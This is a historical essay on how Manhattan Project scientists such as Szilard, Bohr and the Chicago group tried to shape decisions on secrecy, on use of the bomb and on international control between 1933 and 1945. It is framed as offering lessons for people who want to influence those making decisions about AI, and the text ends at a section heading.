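# Atomic scientists' attempts to steer nuclear weapons decisions, and what they show about influencing AI leaders

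## 1933–1942: How the bomb project began and who controlled its decisions

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme, led by the United States with Britain and Canada, that built the first atomic bombs. American aircraft dropped two of them on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Between 1939 and 1946, some of the scientists who helped develop the bomb tried to influence government decisions about whether to use it on a city, who should control it, and how to avoid an arms race with the Soviet Union. Several of them had access to presidents, prime ministers and cabinet secretaries, but officials refused, rewrote or later undid most of what they asked for.

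Some people who hope to influence the development of artificial intelligence now study this episode. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord compares it to another traveller's account of a nearby land, which offers many useful hints but can't serve as a map.

A friendly meeting with a president can be mistaken for success, so it helps to judge the scientists' attempts to influence decisions by three separate tests. Access means the decision-maker heard the proposal, adoption means he acted on it, and durability means the result lasted after the people who proposed it were gone.

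### Why a bomb needed a state

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron (an uncharged particle) strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can break into two large pieces, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows. If two neutrons from each fission each split another nucleus, the number of nuclei splitting doubles every round. Starting from one nucleus, it reaches about 10²⁴ after 80 rounds, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. A small lump does not explode, because too many neutrons escape through its surface. The smallest amount that can keep the reaction going is called the critical mass.

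Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope (or variety) that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so separating them takes enormous plants that exploit the small difference in weight. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, a man-made element. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction runs at a controlled rate, and chemists can then extract it. A reactor that runs on natural uranium also needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to cause fission. Very pure graphite works, as does heavy water, a rare form of water. Uranium-235 and plutonium are called fissile materials because they can sustain a bomb's explosive chain reaction, and most later plans for controlling the bomb relied on controlling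 these materials.

No university could have paid for all this. Ord puts American spending up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP, and peak employment at a little over 125,000 people. About 60 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mainly for separating isotopes, and another 20 per cent to the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. Scientific work, including the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico that designed the bombs, took only about 8 per cent. The United States could afford the total in wartime, as it equalled nine days of the country's war spending. But only a government could risk that much on an unproved idea, and this gave the government the final say over what the scientists' work was for.

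President Franklin Roosevelt had final authority over the project until his death on 12 April 1945. It then passed to Harry Truman, whom Roosevelt had told nothing about the bomb. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was the cabinet member responsible for the project. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development and reported directly to Roosevelt. Bush's deputy was James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard. From September 1942 General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers managed the project, and he chose the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos. Other senior scientists ran parts of the work elsewhere, including Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and Arthur Compton at the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago. Many of the scientists who later objected to the bomb's use worked at the Met Lab, several levels below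 anyone who could decide whether to use it.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The earliest attempt to control the bomb came before anyone knew how to make one. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to London, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933. He applied for a patent on it the next year, and in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The historian Spencer Weart (1976) points out in *Scientists with a secret* that a patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict the use of his own work. Szilard's British colleagues suspected that he was after money. They were just as unenthusiastic about his 1935 proposal that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

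They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the elements he was then considering. Szilard gave up in December 1938 and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he learned that Otto Hahn in Germany had discovered uranium fission, and he sent a telegram to cancel the withdrawal. Ord judges that the patent had almost no strategic effect.

By then Szilard was in New York, without a post. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep quiet if fission turned out to release neutrons, in case Germany built a bomb first. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's *Reminiscences*, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi then explained that the possibility of a chain reaction was remote, about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not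 remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while he took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with borrowed money. Fermi's group found them too. Fermi disliked secrecy on principle, but he deferred to the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back both groups' papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a general arrangement in which laboratories would keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Two leading British physicists, P.M.S. Blackett and John Cockcroft, supported the plan, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed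 to it despite his doubts.

The secrecy plan needed everyone's consent, and it failed because one well-equipped laboratory, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, refused. His team had already reported in March that fission releases neutrons, and in early April he cabled that he meant to publish the rest. Weart reconstructs his reasons from letters and interviews. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and he feared that if rivals published first, he would struggle to raise money for nuclear power. He found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible promoters were two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy, and an inaccurate American press release made it seem that the important facts were already out. His team's next paper, on 22 April, persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction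 was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

A year later, with war under way in Europe, Szilard had more success in persuading colleagues to keep their results secret. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of the physics department, came to agree with Szilard, and Fermi complied. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium, and he too agreed to delay publication.

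Physicists, rather than the government, organized the secrecy around fission research. When Szilard raised secrecy at an official meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves. They did so in June, after two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within a few weeks a committee of physicists controlled all American publication on fission.

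It is uncertain how much this achieved. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, abandoned it, and came to depend on heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is more doubtful, because Soviet physicists did publish an accurate value in the *Physical Review* and the Germans do not appear to have noticed. In July 1940 the Germans worked out for themselves that plutonium could be used in a bomb.

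The censorship lasted, but control of it soon passed from the physicists to officials. Bush took over the government's uranium work in June 1940. According to the Nuclear Museum, he blocked further publication on uranium and barred foreign-born scientists, including Szilard and Fermi, from the committee in charge.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard's most famous move, the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, began as an attempt to keep Belgian uranium out of German hands. In July he visited Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians, and suggested writing to her. Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal, advised Szilard to go straight to the White House instead. Szilard drafted a letter about the possibility of a bomb, Einstein signed it, and Sachs took the letter, dated 2 August, to Roosevelt in October. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt told Sachs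 that the purpose was "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", then called in an aide and said that this required action.

The letter was about as successful as it could have been at gaining access. It led to an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard had planned to ask only for the government's blessing, so that he could raise private money. But when the committee met on 21 October, someone brought up funds, and he mentioned $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 in all. The Army's representative, a colonel, lectured the group that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, politely remarked that in that case the Army's budget might need a second look, and the colonel gave way.

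The $6,000 did not arrive until the following spring. From the end of June 1939 until then, Szilard recalled, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium. He got the committee to meet again only by a kind of threat. He wrote a paper on how to build a reactor, and Einstein let the White House know that it would be published unless someone stopped it. In June 1940 Briggs called together a technical group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, and told them at the start that this meeting would be their last. He explained that if the government spent half a million dollars and the project failed, Congress might ask why the government had relied on men who were not long-standing American citizens.

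Those émigrés had done most of the early work of persuading officials. Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, released in August 1945, that American-born physicists were so unused to military applications that they hardly realised what was necessary. The émigrés saw the danger sooner but had less standing with the officials they needed to convince. After Fermi briefed the Navy in March 1939, one of its advisers telephoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist.

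### MAUD and Oliphant

A British estimate changed minds in Washington. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would need only "a pound or two" of it. An earlier French estimate of the critical mass was 44 tons. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to examine the idea, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of about 3,600 tons of TNT, and that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The estimate of the explosion was good enough for planning, but the cost was too low by a factor of more than 40, by Ord's reckoning. Perhaps no government would have backed the project had it known the true cost.

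The American committee did not see the findings, because Briggs had locked them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over in August 1941 to find out why nobody had answered. He took the case to Lawrence at Berkeley. It reached Bush through Lawrence, at a time when Bush and Conant had come to regard fission as a military dead end and had been close to cancelling the uranium work, according to the History News Network. Szilard said after the war that Congress ought to create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

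Oliphant's influence is easy to exaggerate, however. Bush had evidently begun to change his mind before Oliphant's visit. The historian Barton Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, quotes a letter of 16 July 1941, weeks earlier, in which Bush told Roosevelt that the use of such a bomb "might be determining". Lawrence had also been pressing for faster work since well before that summer.

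On 9 October Bush presented the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as quickly as possible on research but, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, not to start production without further approval. A month later a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that fission bombs might become the main factor in military action within a few years. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Roosevelt approved full production in June 1942, and Groves took charge in September, with the highest wartime priority for materials.

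Einstein's letter led to little spending by itself. By Ord's figures, the programme spent about $15 million in the three years of minor commitment that followed the letter, and about $1.8 billion in the three years after September 1942. The increase can't be attributed to MAUD or Oliphant alone, because the United States had also entered the war and American research had advanced.

Einstein was more famous and had a more direct route to the President than Oliphant, who reached him only through Lawrence and Bush, but Oliphant had more to offer. In 1939 Einstein could offer only a possibility, which Fermi himself rated at one in ten. By 1941 Oliphant could point to a weapon with a design and an estimated cost, which an ally at war had judged feasible. Roosevelt had wanted protection against a German bomb from the start, so he and Bush only needed to be convinced that a bomb would work. The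 request for secrecy was equally easy to grant because it suited the armed forces. None of these early proposals required officials to give up anything they valued. Sharing information with the Soviet Union would have, as would holding back a finished weapon, which Szilard asked for in 1945.

### The scientists lose their say on policy

The meeting of 9 October 1941 that sped up the work also shut most of the scientists out of decisions about its purpose. Bush mentioned to Roosevelt that scientists in Britain were advising on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want that in America, and he reserved policy for Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. OSTI, the technical information office of the US Department of Energy, calls them the Top Policy Group. Bush then instructed the atomic scientists to help make the bomb and not to consider,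 discuss or suggest policy. Ord adds that Bush's diaries make clear that one of his aims was to silence Lawrence and Compton, two of the men whose advocacy had just helped win the commitment.

In March 1942, Bush confirmed in a report, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, that general policy and international relations remained "for the present" with those five, while a separate group handled the technical side. Two of the five, Bush and Conant, were scientists. Other scientists' views on policy had to pass through them, and they were under no obligation to forward those views. Roosevelt did not always take Bush and Conant's own advice. In August 1943, he signed an atomic agreement with Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, over their objections, as Bernstein recounts.

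Ord considers the scientists' exclusion a large mistake. He argues that much of the best thinking on atomic policy came from them, and that Roosevelt could have commissioned their written advice without having to follow it. Secrecy is a weak defence of the exclusion, although Roosevelt insisted on it from the beginning, against the Soviet Union as well as Germany. The scientists already knew that the United States was working on a bomb, so a memorandum from them would have added little risk. Leaks came by other routes, as when a British civil servant passed a summary of the MAUD report to Moscow in September 1941.

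Compartmentalization, the security rule that each worker learns only what the task requires, made the exclusion harder to get around. Smyth wrote that from December 1941 even the heads of the main research programmes were in theory responsible only for their own divisions, although in practice they sometimes discussed the whole project. Written records often left out plutonium and even the bomb itself. Lower-ranking chemists and physicists who wondered what the weapon would do to the postwar world were allowed to discuss it with few colleagues, and nobody in authority had the job of listening to them.

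Officials had not got far on that question either. In December 1942, Bush's *Present Status and Future Program* asked Wallace, Stimson and Marshall to support a request to Congress for at least $315 million. His only recommendation on the postwar international position was that the President give instructions "at the appropriate time".

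## 1943–1944: Niels Bohr's approaches to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr went around the American chain of command to bring both Roosevelt and Churchill an argument about the postwar world. His theory of the atom had made him the most famous living physicist after Einstein. At the end of September 1943 he escaped from occupied Denmark to Sweden in a small boat, and three weeks later the British flew him to England in the bomb bay of a Mosquito aircraft. According to Ord, Bohr had said in 1939 that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory. In England, James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, told him about the plants the Americans were building.

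*J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023) reproduces a 1964 lecture in which Oppenheimer described what Bohr did next. Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, was in charge of the British atomic project, code-named Tube Alloys. He wanted Bohr to join the British scientists in America and strengthen Britain's position there. Bohr agreed, and travelled to the United States late in 1943 with his son Aage. His own aim was to get the American and British governments to talk to the Soviet Union about the bomb before it existed. Anderson approved of this aim, and few others knew about it.

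### The argument for an early approach

Bohr believed that the American lead would not last. The principles of fission had been public before the war, so physicists everywhere knew them in outline. The project, though enormous, had turned out smaller than one might have expected, and the work kept revealing ways to make fissile material more easily and explosions bigger. He set this out in a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, and later published long passages of it in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). Without an agreement on control, he wrote, any temporary advantage might "be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

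He also doubted that the wartime alliance would outlast the war. In the memorandum he put this delicately, as a risk of disagreement over "social and economic problems", but Oppenheimer was certain that Bohr meant Russia. If the allies fell out, each would build bombs in secret for fear that the other was doing the same.

Bohr thought that no ordinary agreement could stop a secret arms race. Each country would have to let others see its science, its industry and even its military preparations, and none would do so without a guarantee of common security in return. He saw the size of this demand as an opportunity. He argued that governments could find out whether the others were sincere only by discussing what each was prepared to concede, and that the openness needed to control the bomb would also reduce the mistrust that made a race likely.

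Bohr wanted the Americans and British to raise the matter with Moscow while the bomb was unfinished, when they could present it as friendly advice between allies. If they waited until they were far ahead, he warned in a second memorandum of March 1945, the same approach might look like "an attempt at coercion". The first step would reveal little, since governments could just ask one another what their attitude would be if the known prospects of atomic physics came true on a scale that called for exceptional action. Scientists who had been friends before the war might make the first, non-committal contacts. None of this required the Americans to slow their work or hand over a design, although the "open world" that Bohr ultimately hoped for would have had few secrets of any kind.

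Bohr said much less about how control would work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that his July memorandum gave no specifics on stages, verification, raw materials, or what to do with existing plants and weapons. These were the hardest parts of the problem. The Americans would have given up their lead for nothing if they opened their plants first and the Soviet Union then backed out. If the Soviet Union opened up first, it would expose itself to a country that still had the bomb.

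Bohr supplied some of the missing detail in his memorandum of March 1945. He proposed that every major industrial and military enterprise be open to international control, and that a standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organization, recommend changes to the rules as the technology advanced. The passages he published still do not specify the order of steps or what should happen to finished bombs.

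Bohr left such questions to "the responsible statesmen", partly out of tact. His tact also made him hard to understand. According to Oppenheimer, he wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk to Stalin or to someone with Stalin's authority, but the published passages of the July memorandum don't mention this proposal or name the Soviet Union. Bohr was also difficult to listen to in person. Groves answered "I have been listening to Bohr" when Oppenheimer asked why he was limping stiffly the morning after bringing Bohr to Los Alamos by train.

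### From Frankfurter to Hyde Park

Bohr approached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of the President. Bohr and Frankfurter had met before, and the Danish ambassador put them back in touch in Washington. Frankfurter already knew something about the project. Early in 1944 he told Roosevelt about Bohr's ideas and took the President's response as encouragement. Frankfurter then asked Bohr, who was about to visit London, to pass a message to Churchill. As Bohr later worded it, the message was that the President saw in the project "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities", and hoped that he and Churchill could find a way to handle it for the benefit of all mankind.

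When Bohr arrived in April 1944, a letter was waiting from Peter Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, inviting him to Russia. Bohr concluded that the Russians were interested in atomic energy. He sent a warm but cautious reply and did not take up the invitation. Anderson had meanwhile displeased Churchill by asking him to let more of the British government consider the bomb's future. But the South African leader Jan Smuts and the president of the Royal Society more or less agreed with Anderson that Churchill and Roosevelt ought to discuss the future when they next met.

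Churchill met Bohr on 16 May, according to *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), a commentary in a Soviet physics journal. The meeting went badly. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, was there but had not prepared him for it, and Bohr hardly got to speak.

Six days later Bohr tried to repair the damage. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he assured the Prime Minister that he had never meant to comment on how the two governments had arranged their joint enterprise. Churchill seems to have taken the message from Washington as interference with that arrangement, which he had good reason to protect. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which he and Roosevelt had signed the previous August, neither government could give a third party information about the project without the other's consent, so Churchill could veto any approach to Moscow. In his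 letter, Bohr discussed competition and control only in general terms and did not mention the Soviet Union. He wrote that the hope for the future lay above all in friendship between the British Commonwealth and the United States. Churchill could easily have read this as support for the exclusive partnership that Bohr wanted to open up.

Bohr returned to America and wrote the July memorandum. Frankfurter showed it to Roosevelt, who received Bohr on 26 August. Bohr left the meeting enormously encouraged. According to *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people*, Roosevelt promised his support and said he would discuss the matter with Churchill in September. Oppenheimer noted that Bohr never quoted the President's words, so the evidence for the promise comes from what others reported. Bohr's letter of thanks, dated 7 September, mentions Roosevelt's wish to see him again,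 but the two never met again.

Roosevelt's manners probably explain much of Bohr's optimism. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on the historian Finn Aaserud, Roosevelt had a reputation for not disagreeing with people to their faces and for raising his objections later with confidants. Frankfurter had already told Bohr that the President was sympathetic, and a polite hearing seemed to confirm it.

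Bohr's letter of thanks may have hurt him, as Oppenheimer thought. In it he suggested again that scientists who had known each other before the war might help to explain to other countries, "with entire regard to security", how much was at stake. He wrote this a few months after one of those scientists had invited him to Russia.

Churchill arrived at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, on 18 September, after a second conference at Quebec. Roosevelt kept no minutes of their talks there, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, but the two men initialed a short aide-mémoire about the bomb. It is dated 18 September. Churchill later supplied the Americans with a copy in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, and a note in the margin of that copy corrects the date to the 19th.

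In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected a "suggestion that the world should be informed" with a view to international control. They agreed to keep the matter in "the utmost secrecy". A finished bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", with a warning that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. The two countries would keep working together on atomic energy after the war, for military and commercial purposes. The last clause called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to ensure that he was responsible for "no leakage of information particularly to the Russians".

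Bohr had suggested a confidential conversation with one ally, not informing the world. He wanted a public announcement only if an agreement followed. The suspicion of him was also misplaced, though Churchill held it strongly and thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (Aaserud, quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe). Bohr was stricter about secrecy than some of his friends. When Einstein heard that Bohr's efforts had failed, he proposed that the two of them alert leading scientists in other countries. Bohr refused because this would break wartime security rules (Byers 2002, *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*).

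### Did Bohr convince Roosevelt?

Bohr saw Churchill in May, wrote the memorandum in July and saw Roosevelt in August. When he went to London in the spring, he brought Frankfurter's report of a conversation with the President. These dates rule out the order of events given by Ord and Byers, in which Bohr won Roosevelt over, Roosevelt then sent him to persuade Churchill, and Churchill blocked the plan.

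Even with the correction, a weaker version of Ord's reading could still be right, in which Roosevelt was interested in August and gave way to Churchill in September. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Aaserud thinks instead that Bohr made little impression on Roosevelt, except as a possible security risk.

The best evidence comes from a meeting at the White House three days after Hyde Park. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that Roosevelt was "very much disturbed in regard to security". He wanted to know how much Bohr had learned, whether he was trustworthy and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Roosevelt said that he had seen Bohr "for a short time and listened to him", whereas Bohr remembered a long conversation. Roosevelt had also apparently claimed ignorance when Frankfurter raised the subject. He may have been protecting a secret, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the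 message Bohr had taken to London.

Bush and Cherwell both vouched for Bohr, but neither could correct the misunderstanding about his ideas, because Bush shared it. Bush believed that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb immediately, use it as a threat against Germany, and have the British and Americans keep the peace by jointly controlling it. This was almost the opposite of what Bohr had proposed. The next day Bush and Groves agreed that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work (Bush, 1944, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*). Bohr was cleared of suspicion, but by Oppenheimer's account he had permanently lost his access to the President.

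At the same White House meeting, Roosevelt asked whether to use the bomb on Japan or only to threaten Japan with it after a full-scale test in America. Bush advised him to put the question off, and he agreed. He was much more definite about postwar policy. He wanted a complete exchange of atomic information with Britain after the war, and he spoke of the need to keep the British Empire strong. A President with those aims was unlikely to fight Churchill over an approach to Moscow, even if he had liked the idea in August. Without minutes from Hyde Park, nobody can exclude a change of mind, but the surviving documents fit Aaserud's reading better than Ord's.

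### Bush and Conant make a related case

That White House meeting alarmed Bush less because of Bohr than because Roosevelt was settling postwar atomic relations with Britain without having asked Stimson or his other advisers, and discussing them in front of Cherwell. Bush thought too close a partnership with the British might badly damage relations with Russia, but he did not feel able to say so with a British official in the room. He said only that he expected scientific publication to resume after the war and hoped the Russians would take part.

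Bush and Conant had sent Stimson a paper on postwar policy a few days earlier, and on 30 September they gave him a fuller memorandum. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Bush and Conant advised in it that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. (The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, a little under five years later.) They also wrote that the Americans could not monopolize the raw materials and that too much secrecy might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They therefore proposed to share scientific information with all countries, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organization carry out inspections.

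They agreed with Bohr about the danger and were more specific than he was about inspection, but they disagreed with him about timing. Bush told Roosevelt that the government should disclose almost everything once the war ended or the bomb had been used. Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union before either happened. The suggestion to inform the world, which Roosevelt and Churchill had turned down at Hyde Park, was closer to Bush's position than to Bohr's.

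The official channel was slow. Bush told Conant that they were not the President's normal advisers on international relations and that nobody had asked them for advice on postwar policy. The most they could do was press Stimson and others to "insist upon giving their advice even if it is not called for". They also did not know about the aide-mémoire. Neither of Bush's records mentions it, and after Roosevelt died the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, so Stimson had to ask the British for one.

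The argument that the monopoly could not last reached Truman through Stimson. On 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after Truman took office, Stimson told him it was "practically certain" that the United States could not keep its position indefinitely (Stimson, 1945, *Memo of Discussion with Truman*). He warned that scientists would probably find much cheaper methods, and that smaller nations might then be able to build bombs. Bohr's supporters had given his memoranda to Stimson after Roosevelt's death, but Stimson could have got the point from Bush and Conant alone.

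Having a cabinet secretary who would repeat his argument helped Bohr more than a single interview with the President, but it did not get him the early approach to the Soviet Union that he most wanted. Oppenheimer thought this urgency was the main difference between Bohr and the officials who agreed with him about international control. Bohr "was for action, and for timely action", and he did not think committees could provide it.

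### Could the plan have worked?

Ord argues that, in hindsight, Bohr's plan had "relatively little downside", because Soviet spies already had the secrets. He leaves open whether it was a good idea given what people knew in 1944, and whether it would have done much to prevent the Cold War.

Ord's own list of spies only partly supports the hindsight claim. By the summer of 1944 Moscow had a summary of the British MAUD report and 237 abstracts or summaries of secret American papers on isotope separation, reactors and plutonium, so it knew about the project and much of the science. But the first detailed description of the implosion bomb on Ord's list, which uses explosives to crush plutonium until it detonates, is from October 1944, after Bohr met Roosevelt in August. The Americans still had something important to lose at the time of that meeting if the plan meant making the Soviets full partners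 in the technology, as Ord describes it. They had much less to lose if it meant telling Stalin that the project existed and asking for talks, which is how Oppenheimer understood Bohr.

Even a bare announcement could have done harm, despite what Soviet spies had already reported, because a government can doubt its spies and an official statement from Washington would have confirmed their reports. By Ord's figures, the Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, despite the stolen papers. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it sped up after the Americans used the bomb. News from Roosevelt in the autumn of 1944 might have brought some of that acceleration forward by up to a year.

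Roosevelt and Churchill could not have weighed any of this, since they did not know about the spies. Bush assured Roosevelt on 22 September that the military side of the work was "very securely guarded". Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had been passing British secrets to Moscow, had arrived at Los Alamos the month before. As far as the two leaders knew, approaching Stalin meant giving up a secret that seemed safe, during the war, and each leader had a partner who could veto it.

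Bohr's case at the time did not depend on espionage, and it is stronger without it. He pointed out that the physics was common knowledge, that any rumour of American success had probably spurred other countries on, and that after Germany's defeat its atomic experts would be available to all the victors. Kapitza's letter suggested that the Russians were already interested. A vague question about future attitudes would have added little to what a capable Soviet physicist could guess. This is a good argument that asking it as a first step risked little, but Roosevelt and Churchill don't seem to have considered it, since they rejected a different proposal.

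It is much harder to show that the first step would have led anywhere. Bohr expected that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once governments had thought about the consequences of refusing. But a government can welcome talks and keep building a bomb. Only inspections carried out in an agreed order would have tested Soviet sincerity, and Bohr's memorandum left them out. He knew that openness would be very hard for the Soviet Union. Even decades later, Suvorov (1985) dismissed the open world as a naive dream in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, a commentary in a Soviet physics journal. Suvorov blamed capitalism for this and thought such openness was possible only among socialist countries.

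Oppenheimer admired Bohr and wished his advice had prevailed, but he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope". He added that Bohr had meant to change the situation in which Stalin would be choosing, so Stalin's conduct in the actual Cold War does not quite settle how he would have responded. Oppenheimer was more confident about the effect on the United States. If it had followed Bohr's advice, he thought, it might have escaped its "rather sleazy sense of omnipotence" and its delusions about what secrecy could achieve.

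## November 1944 to June 1945: The Franck Report and the committee that advised on using the bomb

Bohr made his case alone and in private. A much larger group at the Met Lab in Chicago was reaching similar conclusions, partly because it had time to think about them. The lab had solved most of its technical problems by 1944, while Los Alamos was still racing to finish the bomb. According to Byers, younger Chicago scientists organized seminars on the postwar world despite an Army order to meet only in twos and threes. They did not know that senior colleagues, including Szilard and the German-born Nobel laureate James Franck, were already discussing the same questions.

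In November 1944 a Met Lab committee that included Fermi and Franck put some of this thinking into the Jeffries Report, named after the committee's chairman, the metallurgist Zay Jeffries. Most of the report concerned peacetime research and industry, but it also warned that the United States could not stay safe through secrecy and called for an international authority with police powers over atomic weapons. The committee addressed it to Arthur Compton, and it had no visible effect on policy. By the following spring Germany was close to defeat, and the more urgent question for the Chicago scientists was what the government meant to do with the bomb in the war against Japan.

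### Szilard's meeting with Byrnes

Szilard had once wanted the government to use the bomb. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he wrote to Bush in January 1944 that unless atomic weapons were used in the war, the public would not understand their power and would not make the sacrifices that peace required. He changed his mind as the German threat faded. In a March 1945 memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of an atomic arms race with Russia, suggested delaying the bomb's use, and called for international controls. He also asked for a cabinet-level committee through which scientists could give the government their views.

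Einstein again supplied a letter of introduction, and Eleanor Roosevelt offered an appointment for 8 May. Szilard showed the memorandum to Compton, expecting a scolding for going outside official channels, but Compton said he hoped the President would read it. Less than five minutes after Szilard returned to his office, Compton's assistant came in and told him that Roosevelt had died.

Szilard recalled that he knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt but nobody who could reach Truman. He reasoned that a project so large must employ someone from Kansas City, where Truman had his political base, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary read the memorandum and sent him to James Byrnes, who had held high office under Roosevelt and was now a private citizen in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilard went there in late May with Harold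 Urey, a leading chemist on the project, and Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director. They did not know that Truman was about to make Byrnes Secretary of State.

Szilard argued that using the bomb, or even testing it, would reveal its existence before the government had decided how to handle the consequences, and that Russia might soon build its own. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard answered that the Russians could get rich ore from Czechoslovakia, and that a country as large as Russia very likely had poorer ore of its own. Miners had wanted uranium ore only for its radium, and only rich deposits were profitable at the price of radium. They had therefore ignored poorer deposits, which an atomic programme could afford to use.

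Byrnes also said that the government had spent two billion dollars on the bomb and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord calls this a terrible reason for dropping the bomb and attributes it to the sunk-cost fallacy, vanity or, at best, electoral calculation. Szilard's account suggests that Byrnes also had a practical point. Szilard had come partly to ask the government to keep the wartime research teams together, and Byrnes asked how he expected Congress to pay for more atomic research if it saw no results. Szilard recognized that this was a strong argument, and in retrospect he thought that a secret bomb would have put no pressure on the government to form any policy at all. But a successful test or a public demonstration would also have given Congress a result, without destroying a city.

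Groves had a similar worry about reputations. According to a memorandum that Byers quotes, the Under Secretary of War asked him in March whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves replied that he had heard no such rumour, and that holding back would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work.

The deeper disagreement in Spartanburg was about how Russia would react. Byrnes worried about the Russian troops in Hungary and Romania and thought a show of American military power might make Russia more manageable. Szilard shared the worry but was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea of a show of power, which he expected to start an arms race that might destroy both countries. When Byrnes remarked that a man from Hungary would surely not want the Russians to stay there indefinitely, Szilard felt that Byrnes had lost all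 sense of proportion, and he had rarely been as depressed as he was when he left.

### The Interim Committee decides first

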